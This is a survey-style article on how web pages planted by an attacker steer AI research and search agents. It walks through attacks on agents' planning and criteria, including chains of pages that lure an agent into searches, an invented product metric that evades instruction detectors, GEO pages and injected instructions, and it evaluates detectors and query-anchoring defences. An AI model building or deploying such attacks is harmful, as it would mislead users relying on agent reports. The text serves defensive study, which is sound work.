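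How an agent selects documents also makes a large difference. On the ten-question subset, the same five documents that scored 38.5% on gpt-researcher scored 15.9% on DeerFlow and 7.5% on Perplexica, another open search agent. Perplexica keeps fewer documents and filters them more strictly, and for some questions it kept few or none of the planted ones. The averages for DeerFlow and Perplexica are rough because scores varied so much between questions.

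### Whether early pages matter most

FORGE suggests that a poisoned page does the most damage if the agent reads it before planning. Zhu and colleagues' timing experiment seems to contradict this. They gave DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with the same three models as before, up to three misleading documents at different stages of 100 research tasks. The table shows the percentage of reports that endorsed the false conclusion, averaged over the three models.

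| Where the misleading documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3 | 27.7 | 40.5 |
| In later searches, if they matched the query | 49.7 | 38.7 | 44.2 |
| At the end of the last search results | 83.3 | 87.7 | 85.5 |

Misleading documents that arrived just before the agent wrote its report were about twice as effective as those that arrived at the start, most likely because the agent had no searches left that could find contradicting evidence. WebThinker resisted early documents much better than DeerFlow but was no better at resisting late ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that WebThinker's advantage came from what it found afterwards, not from an ability to recognise misleading documents.

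Part of the difference between the middle and last rows may be due to how often agents saw the documents. The researchers always added them to the last search, but in the middle condition the agent saw them only if they matched one of its queries. This cannot explain the whole difference, though. In Zhu and colleagues' standard test, agents that had retrieved a misleading document endorsed its conclusion in 51–81% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. When the documents were added to the last search, the range was 77–94% of all tasks.

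The experiment measured whether a false claim reached the report, not whether a page changed what the agent read next. An attacker who wants to plant a claim does best when the document arrives late. But a document that arrives after the last search can't change any search, so an attacker who wants to shift the report's coverage has to reach the agent while it is still choosing what to read.

There is direct evidence that early documents affect those choices. In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose search results arrive one after another, with no attacker involved. For each question, the agent received six documents and had to search for a seventh that it needed. The researchers delivered the six documents in eight orders and ran each order twice. In one condition, the agent had to decide whether to search, and for what, after only two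 documents had arrived.

They then compared the sets of documents, A and B, that two runs retrieved:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two runs each retrieve five documents and have three in common, they retrieve seven different documents between them, so the distance is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. To allow for chance, Ren and colleagues subtracted the average distance between two runs with the same order.

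In results published in October 2026, the order of delivery added 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points to the distance across two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and four kinds of question. When the agent waited for all six documents before deciding, the order made little difference. So the documents the agent has when it writes its query matter more than the order in which it reads them.

The effect persisted after all six documents had arrived. When the researchers then asked the agent what it would search for next, the results of its proposed searches still differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than chance would explain, even though every run now had the same original documents. In a further test, GPT-5.6 Luna made its first search either early or after all six documents had arrived, and could then search again. Delivery order added 10.4 points to the distance between the full sets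 of results that different runs retrieved when the first search was early, and 2.4 points when it was late.

Changing the reading path did not always make the agent less accurate. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 30 points more accurate when it waited before searching, but on two others the difference was small enough to be chance. With a second search available, GPT-5.6 Luna was slightly more accurate when it started early (43.6% against 40.9%). The agents had a handful of documents and one or two searches, so the influence of the first few pages might fade over a run with fifty searches, or grow if the agent used them to make its plan.

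KidnapRAG benefits from influencing the agent both early and late in its research. The seed page arrives while the agent is still deciding what to look for, and the chain of pages delays the attacker's answer until the agent has almost finished. In the orchid example, the agent reached the last page on its sixth search and answered in the next step.

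## Planting a new criterion for comparison

A user who names the options to compare leaves an attacker little of the research plan to change, but seldom says how to judge those options. The council that asks about electric and hydrogen buses leaves the agent to decide how much price, range and refuelling time should count. An attacker who gets the agent to add a criterion can help one option without disputing anything already known about either.

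Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding and tested it in their 2026 survey. Of the 34 studies they reviewed, nine covered an agent's planning and twelve covered promotion, but none covered both.

### The test collection and the three pages

The researchers built a closed collection of web pages in which they knew which product was best. For each of 20 real product categories, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes, they invented five competing models and scored them on four ordinary buying criteria. The best product led on three of the four. The attacker's target was the third-place product. Because every brand was invented, no language model could know the answer from its training.

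Qwen3.7-Plus then used these scores to write 18 benign pages for each category: reviews, comparisons, buying guides, forum threads and news articles. A second version kept only six of the 18, to imitate a topic that few people write about.

The attacker added three pages on three new sites, without knowing what the agent would search for:

- The seed page was a buying guide that agreed with mainstream advice. One extra passage introduced an invented measure, said that most reviews overlook it, and claimed that it predicts long-term satisfaction better than the specifications do. The page mentioned the best and second-best products but not the target, and it did not say which product did well on the measure.
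- A laboratory report gave test results in which the target led by a wide margin.
- A technical explainer described the measure and reported the same lead.

None of these pages gave the AI an instruction or called the target the best product overall.

Luo and colleagues compared this with two more familiar attacks, each also limited to three pages. The first, a GEO attack, used an expert review, a comparison and a forum thread that all described the target as the best overall and included statistics and expert quotations. The second used the same three pages but added to each a one-sentence request that AI assistants rank the target first.

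The agent began with three searches. In each of two further rounds, it took notes on what it had read, listed what was still unresolved and wrote two or three follow-up queries. It then wrote a short cited report with a full ranking and a top pick. The researchers ran it on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3. Of the 3,520 runs, 800 compare the three attacks with clean runs, and most of the others test defences.

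### One run, step by step

In one run with Kimi K3, the question was about portable power stations, and the collection held all 18 benign pages. The best product, Wattix Grid, led on three of the four criteria, while the target, Ampere Flow, led on none.

The agent's first, general searches returned both the seed page and the technical explainer. It had now read about the Transient Load Stability Index (TLSI) on two sites that appeared unrelated. In the second round it searched for TLSI by name and found the laboratory report. Its final report ranked Ampere Flow first.

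The agent had come across an unfamiliar measure, TLSI, and reasonably searched for data on it. But no benign page mentioned TLSI, so the data could only come from the attacker's pages. The invented names in KidnapRAG led to the attacker's pages in the same way, although those pages also told the agent what to search for.

The search engine made these pages especially easy to find. It used BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by the query words it contains and gives more weight to rare words. In a common version, a word that appears on n of N pages has the weight

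ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In an index of 363 pages, an abbreviation found only on the attacker's three pages has a weight of 4.6, compared with 2.8 for a word found on all 21 pages about power stations.

### How often the verdict changed

Each row of the table covers 100 runs, pooled across the three models. All figures are percentages except the average rank, where a lower number is better for the target.

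| Benign pages on the topic | Attack | Target was top pick | Best product was top pick | Target's average rank | Agent read an attacker's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | None | 0 | 100 | 3.07 | – |
| 18 | GEO | 0 | 98 | 3.04 | 100 |
| 18 | GEO and prompt injection | 5 | 94 | 2.95 | 100 |
| 18 | Agenda seeding | 16 | 80 | 2.62 | 99 |
| 6 | None | 0 | 100 | 3.02 | – |
| 6 | GEO | 6 | 93 | 2.89 | 100 |
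| 6 | GEO and prompt injection | 1 | 98 | 2.95 | 100 |
| 6 | Agenda seeding | 28 | 64 | 2.39 | 100 |

Agenda seeding made the target the top pick in 16% of runs with many benign pages and 28% of runs with few. It also caused errors that did not benefit the attacker, with the agent picking neither the target nor the best product in another 4% of runs with many benign pages and 8% with few.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the main result. The researchers paired each attacked run with a clean run on the same category, and the two were identical until the first attack page appeared. The target was never the top pick in a clean run, so every pair that differed in this respect differed in the attacker's favour. If the attack had no effect, each such difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the two-sided probability that all b of them go the same way is

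p = 2 × (½)ᵇ

The p-value is about 0.00003 for the 16 agenda seeding successes in the larger collection. It is 0.03 for the six GEO successes in the smaller collection, which is fairly weak evidence that GEO had any effect. It is 0.06 for the five prompt injection successes.

Adding an instruction did little for the attacker, and *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* reported a similar result in June 2026. Instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average across 13 models. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases, while made-up evidence hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2%. Current models seem much better at ignoring instructions in a web page than at doubting false evidence there.

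### Why a new criterion is hard to outvote

When a GEO page calls the third-best product the best, it contradicts other reviews the agent has. Adding a new criterion doesn't contradict those reviews, so it can change the ranking even if the benign pages are right about all four ordinary criteria and the agent believes them.

A simple weighted average shows how little is needed. Suppose the best product averages 8 out of 10 on the four ordinary criteria and the target averages 7. On the invented measure, the best product scores 4 and the target scores 9. If the agent gives the new measure a weight w and the ordinary criteria the rest, the totals are

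best product: 8(1 − w) + 4w

target: 7(1 − w) + 9w

The target ranks first if the new measure's weight, w, is more than 1/6, or about 17%. An agent that treated the measure as a fifth criterion, equal to the others, would give it a weight of 20%. These scores are invented, and a language model doesn't rank products by adding up scores, but the attacker's advantage is similar. Nobody else has published a score on the new measure, so the agent can't check the attacker's score against another page.

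GEO's success in other studies fits this explanation. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, added specially designed text to product entries from Amazon searches. This ranked the chosen product first 80.3% of the time, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The models were ranking search results and did not have to weigh one site's verdict against a majority of reviews. In the experiment by Bi and colleagues, agents often recommended invented brands, but no genuine pages contradicted those brands.

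The agenda seeding study showed that ordinary promotion fails when several other pages have already assessed the product and agree that it isn't the best. GEO may still work against research agents in other conditions, and pages tuned against a particular model might have done better than the general GEO techniques Luo and colleagues used.

### Being read and changing the conclusion

The GEO runs show that citation counts can greatly overstate an attack's success. Across both collections, the agent read a GEO page in all 200 runs and cited one in 199, but made the target its top pick in only six.

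Agenda seeding also lost most of its runs between the evidence and the verdict. Of its 200 runs:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent searched for the invented measure | 160 |
| The report mentioned the measure | 195 |
| The target finished first or second | 59 |
| The target finished first | 44 |

Attackers could almost always get the invented measure into the report, but getting the agent to rank by it was much harder. The other 156 reports might still mislead a reader, since at least 151 of them mentioned the measure.

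A document can also influence an answer without being cited. *ProvenAI* (2026), a paper on tracing the evidence behind generated answers, gives the example of a model asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right documents. The researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the list of citations. This is a single example, and it counts a document as influential even if removing it changed only the citations.

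Commercial systems differ in how much they take from each source they cite. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search, and found that ChatGPT cited fewer sources but that each had more influence on the answer. This may be mostly arithmetic, because each source will usually contribute more to an answer built from four sources than to one built from twenty. Even so, the value of a citation to an attacker depends on which system it appears in.

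Counting only changed verdicts can miss attacks that move an answer partway towards the attacker's goal. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, a language model scored how far each answer had moved from the correct one towards that goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among attacks that used a chain of pages citing one another and failed to win a recommendation, 15% still raised the score by at least 0.3 compared with a clean run. Some of that is noise, but the figure was only 2.5% for hidden instructions, which almost never worked, so most of the 15% is probably a real effect.

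### What the later searches and the seed page add

Agenda seeding is supposed to work by changing what the agent looks for. Luo and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the process, using only Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each figure is the percentage of 80 runs in which the target was the top pick.

| Version | 18 benign pages | 6 benign pages |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack, three rounds of searching | 12.5 | 27.5 |
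| Full attack, one round of searching | 6.2 | not tested |
| Without the seed page, three rounds | 10.0 | 18.8 |

Allowing only one round of searching cut the number of runs in which the attack succeeded from ten to five, and the share of reports that mentioned the measure from 95% to 65%. This is consistent with follow-up queries helping the attacker, though a difference of five runs could be chance.

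The seed page mattered less than its role in the design suggests. Without it, the attack kept 80% of its successes in the larger collection and about two thirds in the smaller one, and the drop in the target's top-pick rate was not statistically significant in either collection. The clearest effect was in the smaller collection, where the best product lost the top spot significantly less often without the seed page.

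The agent often didn't need the seed page because it found the laboratory report or the explainer on its own. In the smaller collection, it first read one of them during the opening round in 82% of runs. In the larger one, it did so in 40% of runs and first reached one through a follow-up query in 53%. Three searches with four results each can return up to twelve pages. The smaller collection had only nine pages on the topic, three of them the attacker's, so an agent could easily find all of them before writing a follow-up query.

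On the real web, a general search would be much less likely to find a laboratory report on an unknown measure. The follow-up query should therefore matter more, since few other pages would match a search for the measure by name. But the seed page would itself have to rank for a general query, and the experiment doesn't show how often it could.

One page reporting the target's lead seems to be enough. When the researchers replaced the technical explainer with a second seed page on another site, the target was the top pick in 30 of 160 runs, compared with 32 in the original version.

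### Why the models differed

The three models resisted GEO and prompt injection about equally well, but not agenda seeding:

| Model | Top pick, 18 benign pages | Top pick, 6 benign pages | First or second place, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the invented measure in all 80 of its reports, more consistently than the other models did, but the measure seldom decided its ranking. Luo and colleagues conclude that recognising promotion and judging whether a criterion deserves weight are separate abilities. The experiment doesn't show why DeepSeek's model was better at judging the criterion. It may have judged the measure unreliable, or it may have favoured the product that led on most criteria. The latter approach would fail if an attacker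 introduced several new measures at once.

Size does not explain the difference. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in its new family, while K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was Kimi's most capable model at launch. Qwen3.8-Flash is also light, using 6 billion of its 125 billion main parameters for each token, according to the Chinese news report *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (Yicai, 2026).

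*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* reports that the earlier DeepSeek V4 Flash recommended the attacker's choice in 20.1% of cases, compared with 14.4% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 7.2% for Kimi K2.6, so we can't assume that DeepSeek's models resist planted evidence in general. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one above. The model versions differ, so either the newer models or the kind of attack could explain the change.

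### How far the result carries over

Luo and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the attack is possible, not as an estimate of how often it would work on a commercial product. The collections were tiny, one model wrote all the benign pages, and the ranking formula did not include site reputation. The attacker's pages made up a seventh of the pages on the topic in the larger collection and a third in the smaller one. Few attackers could reach that share for robot vacuums on the open web, though some might for a specialised industrial part.

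The samples are also small. Even if all 100 runs were independent, a result of 16% would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 24%. The runs covered only 20 categories, with five runs in each, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

All three models ran with thinking mode off, which may have made them easier to fool. In tests by Bi and colleagues, explicit reasoning reduced recommendations of invented brands even without a defensive prompt, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. No one has tested whether reasoning helps as much against agenda seeding. It might help less, because an agent that reasons more about how to compare products could also find more reasons to use a new measure.

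The clean runs were also unusually easy, with the best product ranked first every time. Real products are often more closely matched. In the weighted example above, if the best product led by half a point on the ordinary criteria instead of a full point, a weight of only 9% on the new measure would reverse the order. Open promotion might also work better between close rivals.

Finally, both the measure and its test results were invented, so the steered reports contained false claims. An attacker could avoid false claims altogether by choosing a real but minor criterion. For instance, a hydrogen bus manufacturer could publish accurate pages about refuelling time and argue that councils give it too little weight. An agent would have less reason to reject that criterion than an index that no other source mentions. But independent sources also discuss refuelling time, and the agent might learn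 from them that most buses charge overnight anyway.

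## Detecting skewed reading

An experimenter who plants pages knows which ones they are and can run the same agent without them. A company that operates a research agent knows neither which pages are poisoned nor what the agent would otherwise have read. Most published measures of steering therefore can't serve as alarms:

| Measure | What the experimenter has to know |
|---|---|
| Share of retrieved documents with planted content | Which documents the attacker planted |
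| Share of subtasks that follow the attacker's story | The attacker's story |
| Share of runs that search for an invented measure | The measure's name |
| Distance between the sources in attacked and clean runs | What a clean run reads |
| Movement of the agent's reasoning towards the attacker's answer | The attacker's answer and the correct one |

Pan and colleagues could track their planted story through each stage of the agent's work because they had written it. Almost nothing matched the story when no documents were planted. With five planted documents, 52% of the documents the agent retrieved contained planted content, and 30% of its subtasks and 34% of the notes it used to write its report followed the story. An operator of the same run would see a list of documents and subtasks, with nothing to show which documents were planted or which subtasks followed the story.

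The operator could save reading paths from earlier runs as a baseline, but search results change over time. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, measured this by sending the same 100 queries to Google about a week apart. It lists inconsistent search results among three main causes of variation between runs. The operator also cannot be sure that the earlier runs were free of manipulation.

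Choi and colleagues suggest defending against attacks like KidnapRAG by looking for anomalies in an agent's reasoning and inconsistencies between its steps, but they have not tested either idea.

### Detectors that examine text

A detector that examines each page separately needs no clean run to compare against. One common kind uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words, which are easy to filter out because they have high perplexity.

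*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested three detectors of this kind, all based on GPT-2 models. The researchers compared 300 clean snippets of user-generated content with 300 snippets of the same length that contained planted text. The planted text, written by GPT-4o-mini, made the snippets more fluent than ordinary forum comments. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore have discarded genuine comments and kept poisoned ones.

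Reversing the filter so that it removes fluent text helps only a little. The best of the three detectors had an AUROC of 0.675, meaning it would rank a random poisoned snippet as more suspicious than a random clean one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reversed filter would also discard comments by people who write well.

Operators could instead ask a language model to judge each result. The Cornell Tech researchers calculated that this would increase model calls by 33–61% in the three agents they studied, or by 7–11% if it covered only user-generated content. They did not report how many poisoned snippets it would catch. Dong and colleagues tested a filter that also used a language model, and it caught 44% of planted sites.

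Luo and colleagues tested a narrower detector, which used Qwen3.8-Flash to find and discard pages containing commands to an AI. It caught every page with an injected instruction and discarded no genuine pages. The researchers ran 160 prompt injection attacks on agents using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The attacker's product finished first or second in 11 runs without the detector and in none with it.

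The same detector flagged none of the agenda seeding pages, because they contain no instructions. The attacker's product was the top pick in 20% of runs, the same as before. The checks still increased token use in a clean run by about 69%, from 10,400 to 17,600.

Skewed reading is also hard to detect from the finished report. The Cornell Tech researchers compared each successfully attacked report with a clean report on the same question. The average similarity was 0.86–0.89, depending on the agent, where 1 means identical in meaning. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored only 0.72–0.80, but they answered different questions and so had more reason to differ. Still, one added recommendation changes little in a long report, and a defender has no clean report to compare it with.

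### Counting sources

A defender can also ask how many sources the agent relied on. If source i supplied a share pᵢ of the agent's reading, the effective number of sources is

N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The sum of the squares of each source's share of the reading is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) uses it to measure how much citations cluster in a few scientific fields. N is 1 divided by this sum. It equals the actual number of sources if they all supplied the same amount, and is lower if a few dominate. For an agent that read six pages from one source and one page from each of four others, N is 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 2.5.

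The result depends on what counts as one source. Suppose an agent reads ten pages on ten domains, and one company owns them all. Then

by domain: N = 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10

by owner: N = 1 / 1² = 1

The reading path includes the domains but usually not their owners, and grouping web addresses more carefully doesn't reveal them. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) sorted 131,514 citations by host and then by registered domain, which combines a site's subdomains. The most-cited 21% of hosts supplied 80% of the citations, and the most-cited 18% of domains supplied the same share, so the grouping made little difference. If an attacker registered ten separate domains, grouping by domain would still leave them as ten sources.

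Citations can skew toward sites a platform's owner controls even when there is no attacker. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 24.4% of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin went to sites that Baidu owned or was closely affiliated with, 13.7 times the share those sites received on other platforms. For ByteDance's Doubao, the figures were 25.9% and 13.5 times. Comparing platforms gives a rough baseline without a clean run, but it requires knowing who is behind each site, which is much easier to find out for Baidu's sites than for a link farm.

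Counting sources by owner can also make an agent's reading look narrower than it is. Three Reddit threads belong to one company but may contain the opinions of hundreds of unconnected people.

Several audits of AI search use another measure, the Gini coefficient. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) defines it for U domains, where xᵢ is the number of citations to domain i and x̄ is the average:

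G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

G is 0 when all domains receive equally many citations, and close to 1 when one of many domains receives nearly all of them. It is poor at detecting link farms because an agent that reads one page on each of a farm's ten domains scores 0, the least suspicious value.

Normal values also vary widely. The table compares results from *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), *Don't Measure Once* (2026) and *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), none of which planted any pages.

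| System | *Synthetic Sources?* | *Don't Measure Once* | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.648 | 0.684 | – |
| Gemini | 0.595 | 0.723 | – |
| Perplexity | 0.563 | 0.671 | – |
| Copilot | 0.493 | – | – |
| Google AI Mode | – | 0.782 | – |
| Google AI search, English | – | – | 0.462 |
| Google AI search, Chinese | – | – | 0.500 |
| Baidu AI search, Chinese | – | – | 0.895 |

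Gemini's citations were less concentrated than ChatGPT's in one audit and more concentrated in another, perhaps because the auditors asked different questions. An operator therefore can't use a threshold from someone else's audit. The audits also pooled many answers, whereas an operator needs to judge a single report. Using concentration to detect attacks on research agents is still a proposal.

Simple arithmetic suggests that it would work for some attacks but not others. In the FORGE experiment, about half of the retrieved documents contained planted content. If an agent retrieves 20 documents, ten from one owner and ten from ten different owners, N by owner is only 3.6. An agenda seeding attack might supply three of 12 pages, which gives an N of 8 if the others all have different owners. A clean run that happened to include three articles from one newspaper would have the same N. WARP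 wouldn't change N, because the attacker adds text to a page that the agent would have read anyway.

A defender could instead count the options that the pages favour. In the bus example, this version of N falls from 2 in the clean run to 1.2 in the steered one. The defender can see the imbalance without a clean run, because the question names two options. But someone has to judge every page, and a low number may just mean that most of the honest evidence favours one side.

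### Tracing search terms

Some defences filter an agent's searches by how similar each query is to the root question. A defender can also record which page in the reading path first contained each new query term, a method called term tracing. If one owner's pages introduced the terms behind most of the later searches, that owner has strongly influenced what the agent read.

In the power station example, the agent's search for TLSI traces back to the seed page and the technical explainer, which arrived in the same round. No benign page used the term, so a defender could treat this pattern as a sign of steering. But the name "Linda Lingle" in the Hawaii example can also trace back to a single passage, and that search was a legitimate part of the agent's task.

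In the log study by Ning and colleagues, about half of new query terms had already appeared in retrieved text, so an alarm for every such term would go off in most runs with more than a few queries. A stricter rule could still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 100 is under attack, and a rule flags every attacked run and a fifth of the clean ones. Out of 100 runs, it would flag about 21, and about 20 of those would be clean.

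A sudden change of sources is not a reliable sign of skewed reading either. The most common change agents made in the logs was to move to a related aspect of a topic, and when they did, consecutive searches shared only 7% of their results.

It can also be hard to tell which page a term came from. Nearly identical queries returned mostly the same results, so the agent may have seen a word several times before using it. Exact matching also misses cases where the agent takes an idea from a page but searches for it in different words.

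Term tracing takes few resources, but the operator has to save the text of search results as they arrive because the live web changes. Ning and colleagues propose the adoption rate as an audit signal but have not tested it on attacked runs. Luo and colleagues have tested a related idea, single-source tagging, as a provenance check. For now, term tracing is more useful for choosing which pages a person should inspect than for deciding whether an attack took place.

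### Running the agent again

Without a known clean run, a defender can run the agent again after rewording the question, switching search engines, replacing the first pages the agent sees or blocking one source. A large shift in what the agent reads suggests that whatever the defender changed was influential.

The trouble is that agents seldom produce the same report twice. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions. The experiment, published in February 2026, used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. For two reports that cite the sets of pages A and B, their measure of variation is

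v(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

If two reports cite ten pages each and have four in common, v is 0.6. Across the experiment, v averaged 0.62 for citations and 0.83 for the individual findings in the reports. The experiment had no attacker and used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. On the live web, changing search results would add to the variation.

Retrieval can increase these differences. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find and organise research papers, ran every model three times. Scores varied very little between runs when the models received a fixed set of papers, and more when they had to find the papers themselves.

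An agent's early steps affect its citations most. In another test, Zhai and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and allowed randomness at only one step at a time. At the lower of two randomness settings, variation in citations averaged 0.50 with randomness in the first step and 0.31 with randomness in the third. Replacing the first pages is therefore a good way to expose the influence of a seed page, but it would also change many clean runs. Xiao and colleagues produced different queries in most of their pairs of runs just by reordering genuine documents.

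Operators can reduce some of this noise. Zhai and colleagues made the agent keep its notes and reasoning in a fixed format. For early searches, they also had it draft several sets of queries and run only the queries that appeared in every set. Together, these changes reduced the variation in citations from 0.62 to 0.43 and raised the share of correct answers from 24% to 36%. The changes might not help against a poisoned page that the agent has already read, because the page could influence every set of queries in the same way.

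*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical methods for measuring how consistent an agent's output and path are when a task is reworded without changing its meaning. Such methods could show that two groups of runs differ by more than chance, but not that an attacker caused the difference.

#### The cost of repeated runs

The number of runs rises quickly if the defender tests each source. In the coin-toss version of the bus example, it took ten runs of each kind to reduce the average distance due to chance to about 0.06. Blocking 12 owners one at a time, with ten runs for each and ten with nothing blocked, would take 130 runs. That may be reasonable for a periodic audit or an expensive decision, but not for every question.

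An operator can save money by replaying a run only from the point where the blocked source first appeared. This saves little when testing a seed page, because the agent reads it early. Removing the model's randomness would reduce the number of runs needed, but operators often can't remove it. Zhai and colleagues note that a model reached through an online service can give varying answers even at the setting that is supposed to prevent variation.

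#### When every run meets the same page

Repeated runs reveal nothing if they all contain the poisoned page. If each run has an independent probability e of meeting it, the chance that at least one of r runs avoids it is

1 − eʳ

In the WARP snippet test, a search returned the edited page in 76% of STORM's runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five runs avoids the page is about 74%. The true chance is probably lower, because the 76% covers different questions on a topic, and repeated runs on one question should be more alike. In the agenda seeding experiment with 18 benign pages, the agent read an attacker's page in 99% of runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five runs avoids all such pages is 5%. Even if one does, the defender can't tell which.

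Rewording the question may not help, since popular pages appear for many versions of it. The Cornell Tech researchers found 102 user-generated pages that Gemini Deep Research cited for at least two questions on the same topic. The agent cited one video about cancelling an internet service for 19 questions. Rewording could work better against Xu and colleagues' compromised retriever, because a question about a book's "writer" no longer contains the trigger word "author". Switching search engines would also avoid that retriever, but a popular forum thread may rank well on both engines.

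Blocking a source stops the agent from reading it, but the attacker may have published others. When Luo and colleagues removed the seed page from their agenda seeding attack, the attack kept most of its successes because the other two pages remained. A defender who blocked sites one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered. Blocking all of an owner's sites together would avoid this mistake, but only if the defender knows which sites share an owner.

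## Keeping later searches tied to the original question

An operator who can't tell whether an agent's reading was skewed can still limit how far its follow-up queries stray from the user's original question, which no web page can alter. Pan and colleagues call this root query anchoring. In their tests, one form of it halved the damage from FORGE, their attack on the research plan. Luo and colleagues tested another form against agenda seeding, which plants an invented criterion for comparing products, and the attack succeeded just as often.

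### Reminding the agent of the question

An agent that turns its findings into new questions round after round can drift from what the user asked. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues' defence repeats the original question in the prompt both when the agent turns retrieved documents into subtasks and when it draws findings from a subtask's documents and proposes the next questions. It also prompts the agent for questions that cover different aspects, such as places, periods and mechanisms. The defence deletes nothing, so poisoned pages stay in the search results.

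In July 2026, Pan and colleagues compared this defence with three others on ten questions, with five planted documents each. The agent was gpt-researcher, running o4-mini, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 as before. PRISM is the weighted share of a report's claims that match the planted documents.

| Defence | PRISM | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.50 |
| Filtering out high-perplexity text | 29.3% | 0.50 |
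| Paraphrasing the query | 24.6% | 0.49 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| Root query anchoring | 18.3% | 0.62 |

In the nuclear fusion example, the anchoring reminder weakened the attack but didn't stop it. It cut the share of subtasks that followed the planted story from 77% to 32%, and PRISM from 48% to 27%. It also lowered PRISM on two other agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica, though these averages are rough.

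The rise in quality is harder to interpret. The quality measure, RACE, comes from the DeepResearch Bench test set. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that RACE compares a report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows the user's instructions. A report as good as its reference scores 0.5. The undefended reports scored exactly 0.5000, so they may have been the reference reports.

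The undefended reports were poisoned, so almost anything that kept them on topic should improve their scores. A report on commercial fusion that dwells on "sonofusion", for example, answers the question badly. Pan and colleagues give no quality score for anchored reports without an attack, so it's unclear whether the reminder narrows ordinary research. They also didn't separately test the request for different aspects, which could account for part of the gain.

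### Removing queries that stray

Luo and colleagues let the agent write its follow-up queries as usual and then discarded those that were too far from the root question. If an embedding model turns a follow-up query q into the list of numbers u, and the root question Q into the list v, their cosine similarity is

sim(q, Q) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The agent ran a query only if its similarity reached a threshold. Luo and colleagues set the threshold so that about 90% of follow-up queries from clean runs would pass.

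They ran 160 agenda seeding attacks with the filter and 160 without it, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and published the results in November 2026. The filter reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented metric from 75.6% to 54.4%. But the attacker's product was the top pick in 20% of runs with or without the filter. That share also didn't change with Kimi K3, at 30% of 20 runs.

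One reason is that a search for the metric is on topic. Someone who asks for the best portable power station could reasonably want to know how stable its output is. Queries that named the metric had a lower median similarity to the root question (0.42, against 0.60 for follow-up queries in clean runs), but the two groups overlapped heavily. The threshold removed 39.2% of the 240 metric queries and 9.1% of the 1,072 clean ones.

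A stricter threshold would not separate metric queries well from normal follow-up queries. A threshold of about 0.42, the median for metric queries, would remove half of them. A threshold of 0.60 would remove more, but it would also discard half of all normal follow-up queries.

The agent can also try more than once. If it writes two queries about the metric, and each independently has a 39.2% chance of removal, the chance that at least one gets through is

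1 − 0.392² = 85%

The other reason is that the agent had often found the attacker's pages about the metric in its first round of searching, before there were any follow-up queries to filter. In the larger collection, limiting the agent to one round halved the number of successful attacks, so even a filter that caught every metric query would probably have left about half of them.

### Why the two results differ

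Luo and colleagues describe their filter as following Pan and colleagues' defence, but it works differently. Pan and colleagues' reminder changes which query the agent writes, whereas the filter removes a query and leaves the agent to come up with a better one by itself.

The attacks also differ in how well they fit the root question. FORGE needs the agent to spend subtasks on the attacker's topic, and a question about the current status of commercial fusion gives the agent little reason to spend several on sonofusion. An invented criterion fits a question about which product to choose much better, because the agent needs criteria to answer it.

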